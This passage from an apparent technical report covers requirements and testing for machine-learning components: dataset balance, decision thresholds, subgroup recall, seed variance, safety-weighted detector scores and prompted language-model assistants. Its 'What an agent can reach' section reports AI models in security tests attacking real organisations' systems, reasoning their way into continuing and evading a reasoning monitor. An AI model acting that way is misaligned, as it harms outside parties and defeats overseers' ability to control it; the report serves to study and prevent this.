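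Balance helps most in training. If few training images show wheelchairs, a model may never learn to recognise them, because ignoring them adds little to its training error. Salay and Czarnecki suggest including more examples where an error would be more dangerous, which is a better rule than using equal numbers. Under this rule, the training set would include more images of children who might run into the road than of adults waiting at a bus stop, even if adults are more common. But somebody has to estimate the risks first.

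The braking example in DARS sets quotas instead. At least 10% of road users in the data must be in wheelchairs, 15% on e-scooters and 5% children. The wheelchair quota is surely far above the share of wheelchair users on most streets, while the quota for children may be below their share near a school. Peng and colleagues don't derive the percentages, so a supplier couldn't tell whether 8% would be enough. Quotas are also easy to meet without making the data more varied. A supplier could copy the images of five wheelchair users until they make up 10% of the data, but this would add no new people, chairs or streets.

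Matching real frequencies matters when people or software use the model's output as a probability. Suppose developers train a model to judge lesions on a set in which half are cancer, but in the clinic only 1 in 100 is. The model gives a lesion a 90% chance of being cancer, and on data like its training set this figure would be right. To correct it for the clinic, the developers multiply the odds by the ratio of the real odds to the training odds:

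(0.9 / 0.1) × (1/99) / (1/1) ≈ 0.09

Odds of 0.09 correspond to a probability of about 8%. A doctor who believed the 90% figure might order a biopsy that an 8% probability would not justify. The correction is simple, but it works only if the developers know both proportions and if cancers in the clinic look like those in the training set.

An average result can mislead whether the test data has real frequencies or equal numbers from each group. Suppose a detector finds 99% of people on foot and 70% of wheelchair users, and wheelchair users are 2% of the people it meets. On data with real frequencies it finds about 98% of people, which looks excellent even though it misses 30% of wheelchair users. On data with equal numbers it finds 84.5%, which is not its recall for either group or on a real street. A team can avoid this by collecting enough test cases for each group, setting a minimum recall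 for each, and using the real frequencies only afterwards to calculate how many people the car would miss in a year.

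## Training objectives and test scores

Developers can't directly train a model to meet a requirement such as "find at least 95% of pedestrians in rain". A training algorithm instead reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Developers then compare several trained models and usually select the one with the best test score, such as average precision, but that model may still fail the requirement.

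A common loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over all examples. Suppose two models process 100 images that each contain a pedestrian. Model A gives "pedestrian" a probability of 99% in 95 images and 30% in the other five. Model B gives it 70% in every image. A's average loss is 0.07 and B's is 0.36, so A does much better by this measure. But if the software reports a pedestrian whenever the probability is above 50%, A misses five pedestrians and B misses none.

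Developers can't train directly on recall instead of the loss. A tiny adjustment to a model's internal numbers usually changes none of its yes-or-no answers, so recall stays the same and provides no information about which adjustments help. The loss is useful for training because it changes a little with almost every adjustment, but the team has to check separately whether the model meets the requirement.

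### Errors with different costs

A threshold of 50% makes sense if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which is rarely true. A better threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Suppose a model gives a patient a probability *p* of having a disease, and the model is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the patients to whom it gives 10% have the disease, and so on. Referring the patient to a specialist costs (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm) on average, and not referring them costs *p* × (cost of a miss). Referral is therefore the cheaper choice when

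p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a clinic considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a needless referral, the risk threshold for referral is 1/20, or 5%. If 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk, software with a threshold of 50% refers none of them and misses 100 cases, which is as bad as 1,900 needless referrals. With a threshold of 5%, it refers all of them and makes only 900 needless referrals.

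The model and its average precision are the same in both cases, so that score can't show which threshold is right. The figure of 19 is a judgement about harm to patients, so it belongs in the requirements. If it is left out, a developer who keeps the threshold at 50% decides for the clinic that both errors are equally bad.

The formula also depends on calibration. If the model estimates a 4% risk for patients whose real risk is 10%, none of them will be referred at a threshold of 5%. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) includes calibration among the properties that safety requirements can cover. For example, about 80% of the objects a model detects with a confidence of 0.8 should be real.

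### Rare conditions

As in the lung screening example, most of a model's alarms can be false if the condition is rare. Suppose a model has a sensitivity, or recall, of 90% and a specificity of 90%, which means it correctly clears 90% of healthy people. In a group of 10,000 people with a prevalence of 1%, it flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 990 of the 9,900 who are not. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are true.

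Accuracy doesn't measure the share of alarms that are true. It is 90% here and would also be 90% on a test with equal numbers of ill and healthy people, where 90% of the alarms would be true. Even a sensitivity of 100% would raise the share of true alarms only to about 9%. For half of the alarms to be true, the specificity would have to be about 99.1%.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) sorts 22 scores for yes-or-no classifiers by whether they depend on prevalence when sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. Eleven do, including precision. A requirement for a minimum precision is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the prevalence at which the team will measure precision.

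### Averages and small groups

An overall score depends mostly on the conditions that are common in the test data. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) trained the object detector YOLOv12 on a public set of driving images labelled with weather and time of day, then counted how many people it found in each combination.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
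| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

If the detector had found all 22 people in the fog, its overall recall would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. A team that looked only at the overall figure would miss the problem. The team could find it here because somebody had labelled the weather, but it could not find a similar problem in a group that nobody had labelled.

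The overall figure also changes with the mix of conditions, as it did for the detector that missed 30% of wheelchair users. Burton treats a measured failure rate as only a proxy for the real one, because nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs on the road.

Separate limits for each condition avoid both problems, but they need enough data in every condition. The 22 people in the fog are enough to suggest poor performance, since the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 8% to 45%. The interval would be wider if several of the people were in the same image. But 22 people are too few to show good performance, because even if the detector had found them all, a team could have claimed with 95% confidence only that recall was above about 87%. To support a limit of 95%, the detector would have to find 59 people out of 59.

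Herd and colleagues calculate the uncertainty of each result as 2/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of people. The uncertainty is 0.083 for the fog and 0.0005 for clear daytime. They class the fog as a condition where recall appears adequate but uncertain, and recommend testing more in the fog or keeping the car out of it. The advice is sensible, but a recall of 23% doesn't look adequate, and testing alone won't improve it.

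*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same calculation to a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The uncertainty is only 0.0008. But if the requirement were 95% recall, this test would not quite be enough to show with 95% confidence that the detector meets it, because the lower limit is about 94.9%.

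Sample size is only part of the uncertainty. The formula would give the same result even if all 2,440 cones came from one sunny afternoon. The cone study therefore adds uncertainty to account for doubts about the dataset, though somebody has to judge how much. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) distinguishes between the integrity of evidence, which confidence intervals describe, and its validity, which they don't. Shahbeigi and Hawkins point to a 2024 proposal by Herd and Burton to adjust performance scores for calibration and dataset coverage as well as sample size. A team could also report these factors next to the score, which would make it easier to see why a result is weak.

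### Models with equal scores

Two training runs with the same data and code usually produce different models, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied how much the choices matter in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

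In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on the altered images. Copies of a larger, more accurate classifier varied less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast.

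D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated for the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. A referral threshold that suited both copies in the laboratory could therefore be wrong for one of them in a clinic with the new camera. For ten models that identify skin conditions, accuracy within some skin types varied more than overall accuracy, but chance could explain most of the difference.

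Underspecification differs from a fault in the data. In a case that D'Amour and colleagues cite, doctors had marked suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and a model learned to rely on the ink. Retraining with another seed wouldn't help, because the ink predicts the label in the training data. When a process is underspecified, some retrained copies may behave well and others badly, and the usual test can't distinguish them.

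Researchers have since found the same pattern in newer models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained six adapted versions of a speech recognition model built on a language model, each with a different random seed. The versions' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but up to 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The version that did best on the first test did worst on the second. The seed also changed how unequally the model treated ethnic groups. More than doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced this effect but didn't remove it. The study covers only English and one family of models.

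Other properties can vary even more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds in the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that no small change to the input can alter the model's answer. Individual answers can also differ between models with the same accuracy. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two versions of a language model that are each right 60% of the time but agree on only 20% of their answers, the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy.

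Seed variation also makes it harder to tell whether one method is better than another. Scores from two runs of the same process should differ by more than about 2.8 standard deviations only one time in 20. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) ran simulations for medical imaging in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, assuming a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between seeds. Two models' scores then had to differ by more than about 3 points to give confidence that the better score reflected a better method. They took the 1-point figure from studies with small datasets and expect less variation on larger ones.

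A team with a requirement to meet therefore has to test the exact model it will release, and test again after retraining. It should also write separate requirements for the behaviour it needs on new cameras or in fog, because the ordinary test doesn't show how the model will behave in those conditions. It could then train ten copies and keep the one that does best in fog. But some of that copy's advantage may be luck, so the team would need fresh images of fog for the final test. The study of certified robustness cites an earlier finding that seeds which did better on one test set did no better, on average, on a second.

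### Optimising for the specification

Adding requirements creates a new problem if developers then work towards the tests. Roth and colleagues define specification overfitting as improvement on a specified metric at the expense of the main task or of the broader property the metric was meant to capture. For example, a team might require a pedestrian detector to give the same answer when an image changes slightly. A detector that never reports a pedestrian meets this requirement 100% of the time but misses every pedestrian.

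In a more likely case that is harder to spot, a team tests robustness to fog by adding artificial fog to clear images, then adds the same artificial fog to its training images. Recall might rise from 60% to 85% in artificial fog but stay at 60% in real fog, so the test result would improve without the car becoming any safer.

To find out how researchers deal with this risk, Roth and colleagues searched major conferences and journals from 2018 to mid-2023 for papers that measure or improve fairness, robustness or specific abilities. They analysed 74, mostly chosen because other researchers cited them often:

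- 62 of the papers try to improve the metric as well as measure it. Of these, 35 optimise it directly at least in part, for instance by training on the same kind of examples they test on.
- 48 check for side effects on other metrics or look closely at performance on the main task, but only two do both.
- 59 give no advice on how developers should use the metric, and only one gives concrete advice.

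The survey shows that researchers often don't check thoroughly for specification overfitting, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. The highly cited papers it covers, which go up to 2023, may also not represent what companies do now.

Roth and colleagues also argue that the EU's AI Act implicitly assumes that some metric can measure each requirement accurately, and that changing a system to satisfy the metric won't make the system worse overall. If the harmonised standards name particular robustness tests, providers will have a strong reason to optimise for them. A simple protection is to measure the same property in a second way that developers don't use during training or selection. For the fog detector, that could be a set of real foggy images that only the testers have.

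### Weighting errors by their consequences

Average precision counts a missed car 100 metres away on a side road as heavily as one directly ahead. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes weighting each error by the effort the self-driving car would need to avoid a collision. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) compares the path the car would plan from the detected objects with the path it would plan from the real ones, so errors that don't change the plan count for little.

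Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, score each detected object with a geometric measure called USC. The score is highest if the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. If the near side of a truck is 20 metres away, a box that starts at 19 metres gets the full distance score, while one that starts at 21 metres loses about 5%. An ordinary overlap score could be the same for both boxes, though the second might make the car brake too late.

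Two research groups have measured how well different scores for detectors predict collisions in a simulator. Liao and colleagues report results from their earlier study. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 detectors in the same simulated car. In the table, 1 means a perfect linear relation between the score and collisions, and 0 means none.

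| Score | Correlation in Liao and colleagues | Correlation in Schreier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.699 | 0.903 |
| NDS, which adds errors in position, size, heading and speed | 0.806 | 0.907 |
| NDS averaged with USC | 0.925 | not tested |
| Average precision with more weight on near objects | not tested | 0.955 |
| Average change in the planned path | not tested | 0.770 |

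In both studies, a score that gave some weight to consequences did best, but the differences are less certain than they look. With 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.903 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.97, which includes 0.955. The detectors were also not fully independent, because they were eight designs, each tested halfway through training and at the end. Average precision has very different correlations in the two studies, which suggests that the choice of simulator, planner and detectors may matter as much as the choice of score. The score based on the planned path, which seems closest to the driving task, did worse than plain average precision.

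Liao and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an end-to-end driving model that also outputs detected objects. They changed its training loss to put more weight on the parts of each object nearest to the car. The collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but NDS, a standard detection score, also fell, from 52.43 to 51.46. A team that selected models by NDS would have kept the version with more collisions. These figures are averages over ten training runs, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the differences. But the evaluation used recorded drives, in which other road users can't react to the car. For two ordinary detectors, the same kind of change improved both the standard scores and the safety score, so these scores don't always conflict.

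A good correlation isn't enough to convert a score into a number of accidents. Liao and colleagues attempt this conversion for an intersection where roadside sensors help automated cars. They estimate that a gain of 7.5 points in a safety-weighted score would prevent 2.81 of 5.48 collisions a year. By the same formula, a gain of about 15 points would prevent all of them. The calculation bases the variation in collisions on the random differences expected between years, which are unrelated to the detector's quality. The estimate shouldn't be the basis for a requirement, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on strong assumptions.

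### The case for simple scores

Average precision and similar scores are worth keeping. Calculating them took Schreier and colleagues about four minutes per model, compared with three days for the simulated drives, and the scores already correlated strongly with collisions. A supplier can also calculate them without knowing which planner the carmaker will use, and customers can use them to compare suppliers.

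Weighted scores include decisions that people may not notice. When Schreier and colleagues gave near objects more weight in average precision, the score predicted collisions better but overall driving performance worse, because it favoured cautious cars that completed less of their route. Developers can also overfit to a safety score. For example, a detector could get full marks on USC by drawing every box too large and too near, but the car would then brake for vehicles that were not in its way. Liao and colleagues combine USC with NDS, which penalises such boxes. Two other proposals for safety scores, *EPSM* (2025) and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), warn that a good score doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle.

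Separate limits have a drawback too. A model that meets all 20 of its limits will still fail at least one test 64% of the time if the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of failing it by bad luck. The team then has to collect more data or will be tempted to repeat the test until the model passes.

These objections apply mainly to replacing simple scores altogether. A team can compare candidates every day by average precision, test the best few in a simulator, and accept a model only if it meets the limits for each important condition. It would help to choose those conditions by how much harm an error could do, and to keep the list short enough to collect adequate data for each.

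## When the component is a prompted language model

In the examples so far, the people building a system could decide how to train its model, or at least tell a supplier which data to use. Many companies now start from a large language model that another company has trained on huge amounts of text for general use. They give it written instructions, called a prompt, and connect it to their own software. Such a company, called an integrator, can't set data requirements or choose the training loss, and usually can't see the training data. Its specification consists of the prompt, any examples in the prompt, the tools the model may use, the checks on the model's output and a set of test cases.

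### What AMLAS doesn't cover

The York methods only partly help integrators. Paterson and colleagues note that AMLAS is mainly for traditional components, such as image classifiers, not for generative models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page mentions no version for language models.

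Part of the difficulty is that two organisations now share the safety work. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for questions about a model that don't depend on any product, such as whether it will explain how to make a bomb, and "downstream" for safety in a particular context of use. A model's maker can do the upstream work, but it can't test whether a clinic's assistant recognises an urgent message from one of that clinic's patients.

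York's more recent work therefore concentrates on the whole system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a safety argument at that level, and *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) builds on it for integrators who use closed models in safety-critical settings. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026) advises organisations with riskier uses to build a system around the model to compensate for the model's errors. He expects this to take about as much effort as developing custom software, and says society still has to develop the standards for it.

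### A clinic's appointment assistant

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant that "lets registered patients book, move and cancel routine appointments by text message". The table lists five requirements derived from this purpose, with a prompt clause, a control outside the model and a test case for each.

| Requirement | Prompt clause | Control outside the model | Test case | Can the clinic enforce it? |
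|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients see and change only their own appointments | Discuss only this patient's appointments | The booking tool opens only the signed-in patient's record | "When is my wife's scan?" | Yes, by permission |
| Nobody loses an appointment by mistake | Repeat the date before cancelling | The tool cancels only after the patient taps a button | "Can't do Tuesday", from a patient with two appointments that day | Mostly, though patients may tap without reading |
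| The time in the message matches the booking | State the date and time | Code compares the message with the booking and blocks a mismatch | "Next Friday", sent on a Thursday | Yes, if the code can read the date |
| Patients with urgent symptoms get the emergency number at once | If a message suggests an emergency, give the number first | A filter catches phrases such as "chest pain" | "It feels like someone is sitting on my chest" | Only in part |
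| The assistant gives no medical advice | Offer an appointment instead of advice | Another model flags replies that look like advice | "Should I stop my tablets before Thursday?" | Only in part |

A prompt clause makes the right behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it. A permission works whatever text the model produces, as long as the code enforcing it is correct. An output check stops only the errors it can recognise. A test case doesn't stop errors, but it may alert the clinic to a problem before patients notice it. The clinic should therefore put as many requirements as it can into permissions and ordinary code.

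The urgent messages are the hardest part. If two of the clinic's 400 weekly messages are urgent, an assistant that misses 5% of urgent messages will miss about five a year. To support a claim that the assistant misses at most 1%, the clinic needs to test it on about 300 varied urgent messages without a miss, the same number as for people with umbrellas. The clinic should also run each test case several times, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. A model that handles a message correctly 90% of the time will pass three runs in a row 73% of the time.

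### Requirements that nobody stated

The clinic will also have requirements it never thought to write down, such as offering an interpreter to a patient who writes in poor English. According to *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), programmers report that they often have to add such tacit knowledge to a prompt after seeing the model make a mistake.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested whether models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20 and checked three models' answers against the full list, grading with either a program or another language model.

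In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Models did this for 70.7% of format requirements, but for 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. Warning travellers about bad weather is one example, and the clinic's interpreter would be another. On average, accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower when the prompt left it out.

These shares depend on the list of requirements. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, drafted the list, and a requirement stayed on it if at least one of three people considered it important. A clinic's own list could give quite different shares. The difference between format and conditional requirements probably applies more generally, since good formatting is useful in almost every product and model makers train for it.

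Models also met unstated requirements less consistently. When Yang and colleagues moved the same prompts to another version of a model, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o's answers were 48% less likely to be easy to skim. When the rest of the prompt changed, results varied more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Integrators may not control when a model changes, because model makers sometimes update a model without telling customers.

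Running a prompt many times and looking for disagreement can miss gaps in the prompt. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this method on programming tasks with details missing. For 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test set, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved the same way. Every attempt followed the same reading of the task, so there was no sign that anything was missing. Similarly, ten identical replies to a patient don't show that the clinic would have wanted that reply.

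### Why stating everything doesn't work

Putting every requirement in the prompt can make a model less reliable at meeting each one. Yang and colleagues found that models met requirements 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated only one, but GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% when it stated 19. If each requirement failed independently 15% of the time, only about 5% of answers would meet all 19.

Two studies from 2026 used programs to grade answers and directly measured the share that were fully correct. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for short essays that followed between 10 and 160 rules, mostly about words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. A model that followed each rule independently 96.5% of the time would match the result for 40 rules, but it would also follow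 all 80 rules in about 6% of essays. Claude Sonnet 5's reliability on each rule must therefore have fallen between 40 and 80 rules, perhaps because dozens of required words are hard to fit into a short essay.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) found a much lower limit. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, met every constraint less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the models fell below half at three or fewer. These constraints were harder, such as writing an essay without the letter "e". A prompt therefore has no fixed maximum number of rules. Newer models can probably follow more rules, but a clinic has to test its own prompt at its full length.

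Researchers disagree about why models drop instructions. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss to interference between instructions, which suggests that rewriting the prompt could help. Vasileva measured how often pairs of constraints failed together and found that failures were nearly independent. If that is right, rearranging the rules won't help much, and the model has to become more reliable on each one. In her tests, asking a model to plan first made no difference, and letting it correct itself or try five times raised the number of constraints it could handle by only one or two. Failures accumulate in both studies, and *Instruction Stacking Collapse* notes that no error message appears when a model drops a rule.

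Long conversations make this worse. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a study in which compliance with even a single instruction fell by more than 11% over 50 turns. In another study, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 percentage points. The clinic's software could automatically repeat its most important clauses there.

Leaving details out of a prompt more often hurts than helps. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports average gains of between 15% and 82% when users followed guidelines on what to include for a particular task. But extra detail can also mislead a model. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), several models consistently did better on 47 programming problems when researchers made the descriptions vaguer or left parts out.

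Yang and colleagues' solution is to search for the subset of requirements worth stating in the prompt. For prompts with 19 requirements, this raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. It works because models already meet many requirements without instructions. But the best subset depends on the model, so the team should keep the full list of requirements outside the prompt and test all of them after every change. Average accuracy would also be the wrong target for the clinic, because the search could drop the clause about emergencies in exchange for better formatting.

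### Criteria that change during grading

All these tests depend on people knowing what a good answer is before they see one. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine professionals setting up tests for a language model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. The professionals marked answers as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen looked for automatic checks that agreed with their marks. The professionals needed criteria to mark the answers, but they also worked out those criteria as they marked. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

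Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad answer, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns.

Participants could also agree on the wording of a requirement but mean different things by it. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same check, a few lines of code that looked for the symbol, but it was right only for the second participant.

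Later studies found similar changes in other tasks. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, and their standards shifted between them. The researchers estimated the shift from each person's ratings of a set of control ideas and subtracted it before comparing the waves. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who graded chatbot answers became more familiar with their criteria from one round to the next, but not necessarily more accurate. Drift can therefore be noise as well as learning, as with the experts who relabelled web pages in the study by Kulesza and colleagues.

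Some drift is useful, because nobody can foresee every kind of bad answer. For this reason, Attune, a tool presented in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), derives scoring rules from examples. But people may also lower their standards to match what the model produces. If the clinic's staff saw several replies that gave the emergency number last, they might start to accept it anywhere in the reply. A reasonable rule is to let graders add criteria freely, but relax one only with a written reason and approval from whoever is responsible for patients' safety.

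### Language models as graders

Nobody at a clinic will read thousands of test replies, so teams often use another language model to grade them. *PRISM* (2026) uses one to assess whole conversations, including which tools the assistant called and whether it used mandatory wording. This suits the clinic because a polite reply doesn't help if the assistant booked the wrong day.

Model graders tend to be too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models graded feedback on faulty programs. Most accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Suppose a grader with rates of 96% and 25% marks 100 good replies and 100 bad ones. It accepts 96 of the good and 75 of the bad, so the measured pass rate is about 86% when the real rate is 50%. Kutomanov cites a test in which a model grader passed 66% of answers as meeting all ten instructions, while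 a program passed only 21%.

Yang and colleagues' graders agreed with people 95.6% of the time, so good graders are possible for narrow questions. But when bad replies are rare, overall agreement, like accuracy, can be high even if the grader misses most of them. The clinic should therefore measure how many known bad replies its grader catches, and repeat the measurement when the grader changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) shows that a new version of the grading model can give different grades to the same text.

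### The model maker's rules and the law

Some makers publish a specification of how their models should behave, which applies alongside the integrator's prompt. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, ranks OpenAI's own rules above the integrator's instructions, and those above the user's. If the clinic's prompt conflicts with one of the maker's rules, the model is supposed to follow the maker's rule. The clinic can use the published document to guess which requirements a model will meet without being told, but the document describes what the maker is aiming for, so the clinic still has to test whether the model meets them.

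A usage policy, by contrast, is part of the contract and binds the integrator. It may forbid some uses or allow them only under certain conditions, for example that a qualified person reviews medical advice. The clinic should read the policy before writing the purpose statement, because a better prompt can't make a purpose that violates the policy permissible.

In the EU, the integrator may also take on a provider's legal duties. The AI Act's Article 25 rule about giving a system a high-risk purpose, described earlier for a text-ranking tool, explicitly covers general-purpose AI systems. Booking routine appointments probably isn't a high-risk use, but the Act lists triage of emergency patients as one. If the clinic extended the assistant to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, it would probably be giving the system a high-risk purpose, even if it kept the same model and changed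 only a few sentences of the prompt.

The Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation about a model's capabilities and limits, with exceptions for some open models. This documentation helps integrators choose a model, but it can't replace the data requirements they were unable to set. A maker whose usage policy clearly rules out high-risk uses may be exempt from the duty, described earlier, to help a new provider.

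### What an agent can reach

The clinic's assistant is a simple agent, meaning a language model that takes actions through tools. An agent's conditions of use include everything its tools can reach, such as files, accounts and networks. A mistake in this list can be as serious as leaving a weather condition out of a car's conditions of use.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident. In each test, a model had to find secret information on a fictional target. According to the prompts, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

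In Jackson and Zave's terms, "the model can't reach any real system" was a domain assumption, and it was false. The testers had relied on it instead of a requirement about which systems the model could attack. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. It later concluded that the models' conduct was also at fault. They had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and had pursued the task recklessly. To test this, its researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, continued its harmful actions even when there were clearer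 signs that the system was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation, it went ahead much less often.

A clear statement of scope would probably have helped the model that assumed it had permission, but it might not have stopped Mythos 5. Anthropic has since added a test with a misconfigured task that the model can't solve within the permitted scope. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these rates apply outside a simulation. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

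The clinic could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose its developers test the assistant with a prompt that describes all the patients as fictional, but someone has connected the booking tool to the live system. The assistant then cancels real appointments, and its replies look exactly as they should in a test. To prevent this, the developers can give the test version a password that doesn't work on the live system and have a program confirm before each run that the test version can't reach it.

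That program shouldn't rely on the assistant's account of its surroundings. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

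## How requirements are lost between teams and over time

Different groups often know different parts of the requirements for a model, and when one group doesn't pass on its part, the next has to guess. At a carmaker, safety engineers know how much time the car needs to brake, while a supplier's data scientists choose the training loss and the threshold. A labelling firm decides whether a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, perhaps without knowing that the labels are for a braking system.

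### What teams don't tell each other

In interviews for RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), 65 data scientists and engineers most often attributed failure to people misunderstanding or miscommunicating the problem they wanted AI to solve. According to TechSpot, all of them had spent at least five years building models in industry or academia. News reports often lead with a failure rate of 80%, but ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* explains that RAND took this figure from other research, not the interviews.

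In an example from RAND that the blog IP Carrier (2024) quotes, business leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price when they need the price with the greatest profit margin. Even a request for the greatest profit margin would be ambiguous. Suppose the product costs $6 to make, and the company can sell 100 at $10, 80 at $12 or 10 at $20. The $20 price has the highest margin, 70%, but yields a total profit of only $140, while the $12 price has a 50% margin and yields $480. A data scientist who took the request literally would recommend $20, though the company would probably prefer $12.

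In *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University looked for gaps like this across whole projects. They interviewed 20 practitioners and collected 140 mismatches, which are problems caused by one group's false assumption about part of the system. They attributed these to 232 pieces of information that somebody had failed to pass on.

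| Subject of the missing information | Share of the 232 | Most common gap within it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and data, and specifications of the model (17% each) |
| Computers the model runs on | 16% | Logs and measurements from operation (54%) |
| Task and purpose | 15% | Business goals (29%) |
| Raw data | 10% | How, when and where someone collected the data (48%) |
| Development environment | 9% | Programming languages and tools (45%) |
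| Data during operation | 8% | Statistics to compare with the training data (37%) |
| Training data | 6% | How someone prepared it from the raw data (62%) |

In the task and purpose category, one data scientist described a typical assignment as "we have a lot of data. Go do some data science to it". In the largest category, software engineers sometimes received test data from the data scientists but still couldn't test the model properly, because the data included exact expected outputs instead of an acceptable range and left out faulty or unusual inputs.

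Lewis and her colleagues counted a problem only if sharing information would have prevented it. For example, they excluded a project that had too little data. The study therefore shows what kinds of information go missing, but not whether poor communication causes more failures than poor data. Most of the interviewees were data scientists, and all were existing contacts of the researchers.

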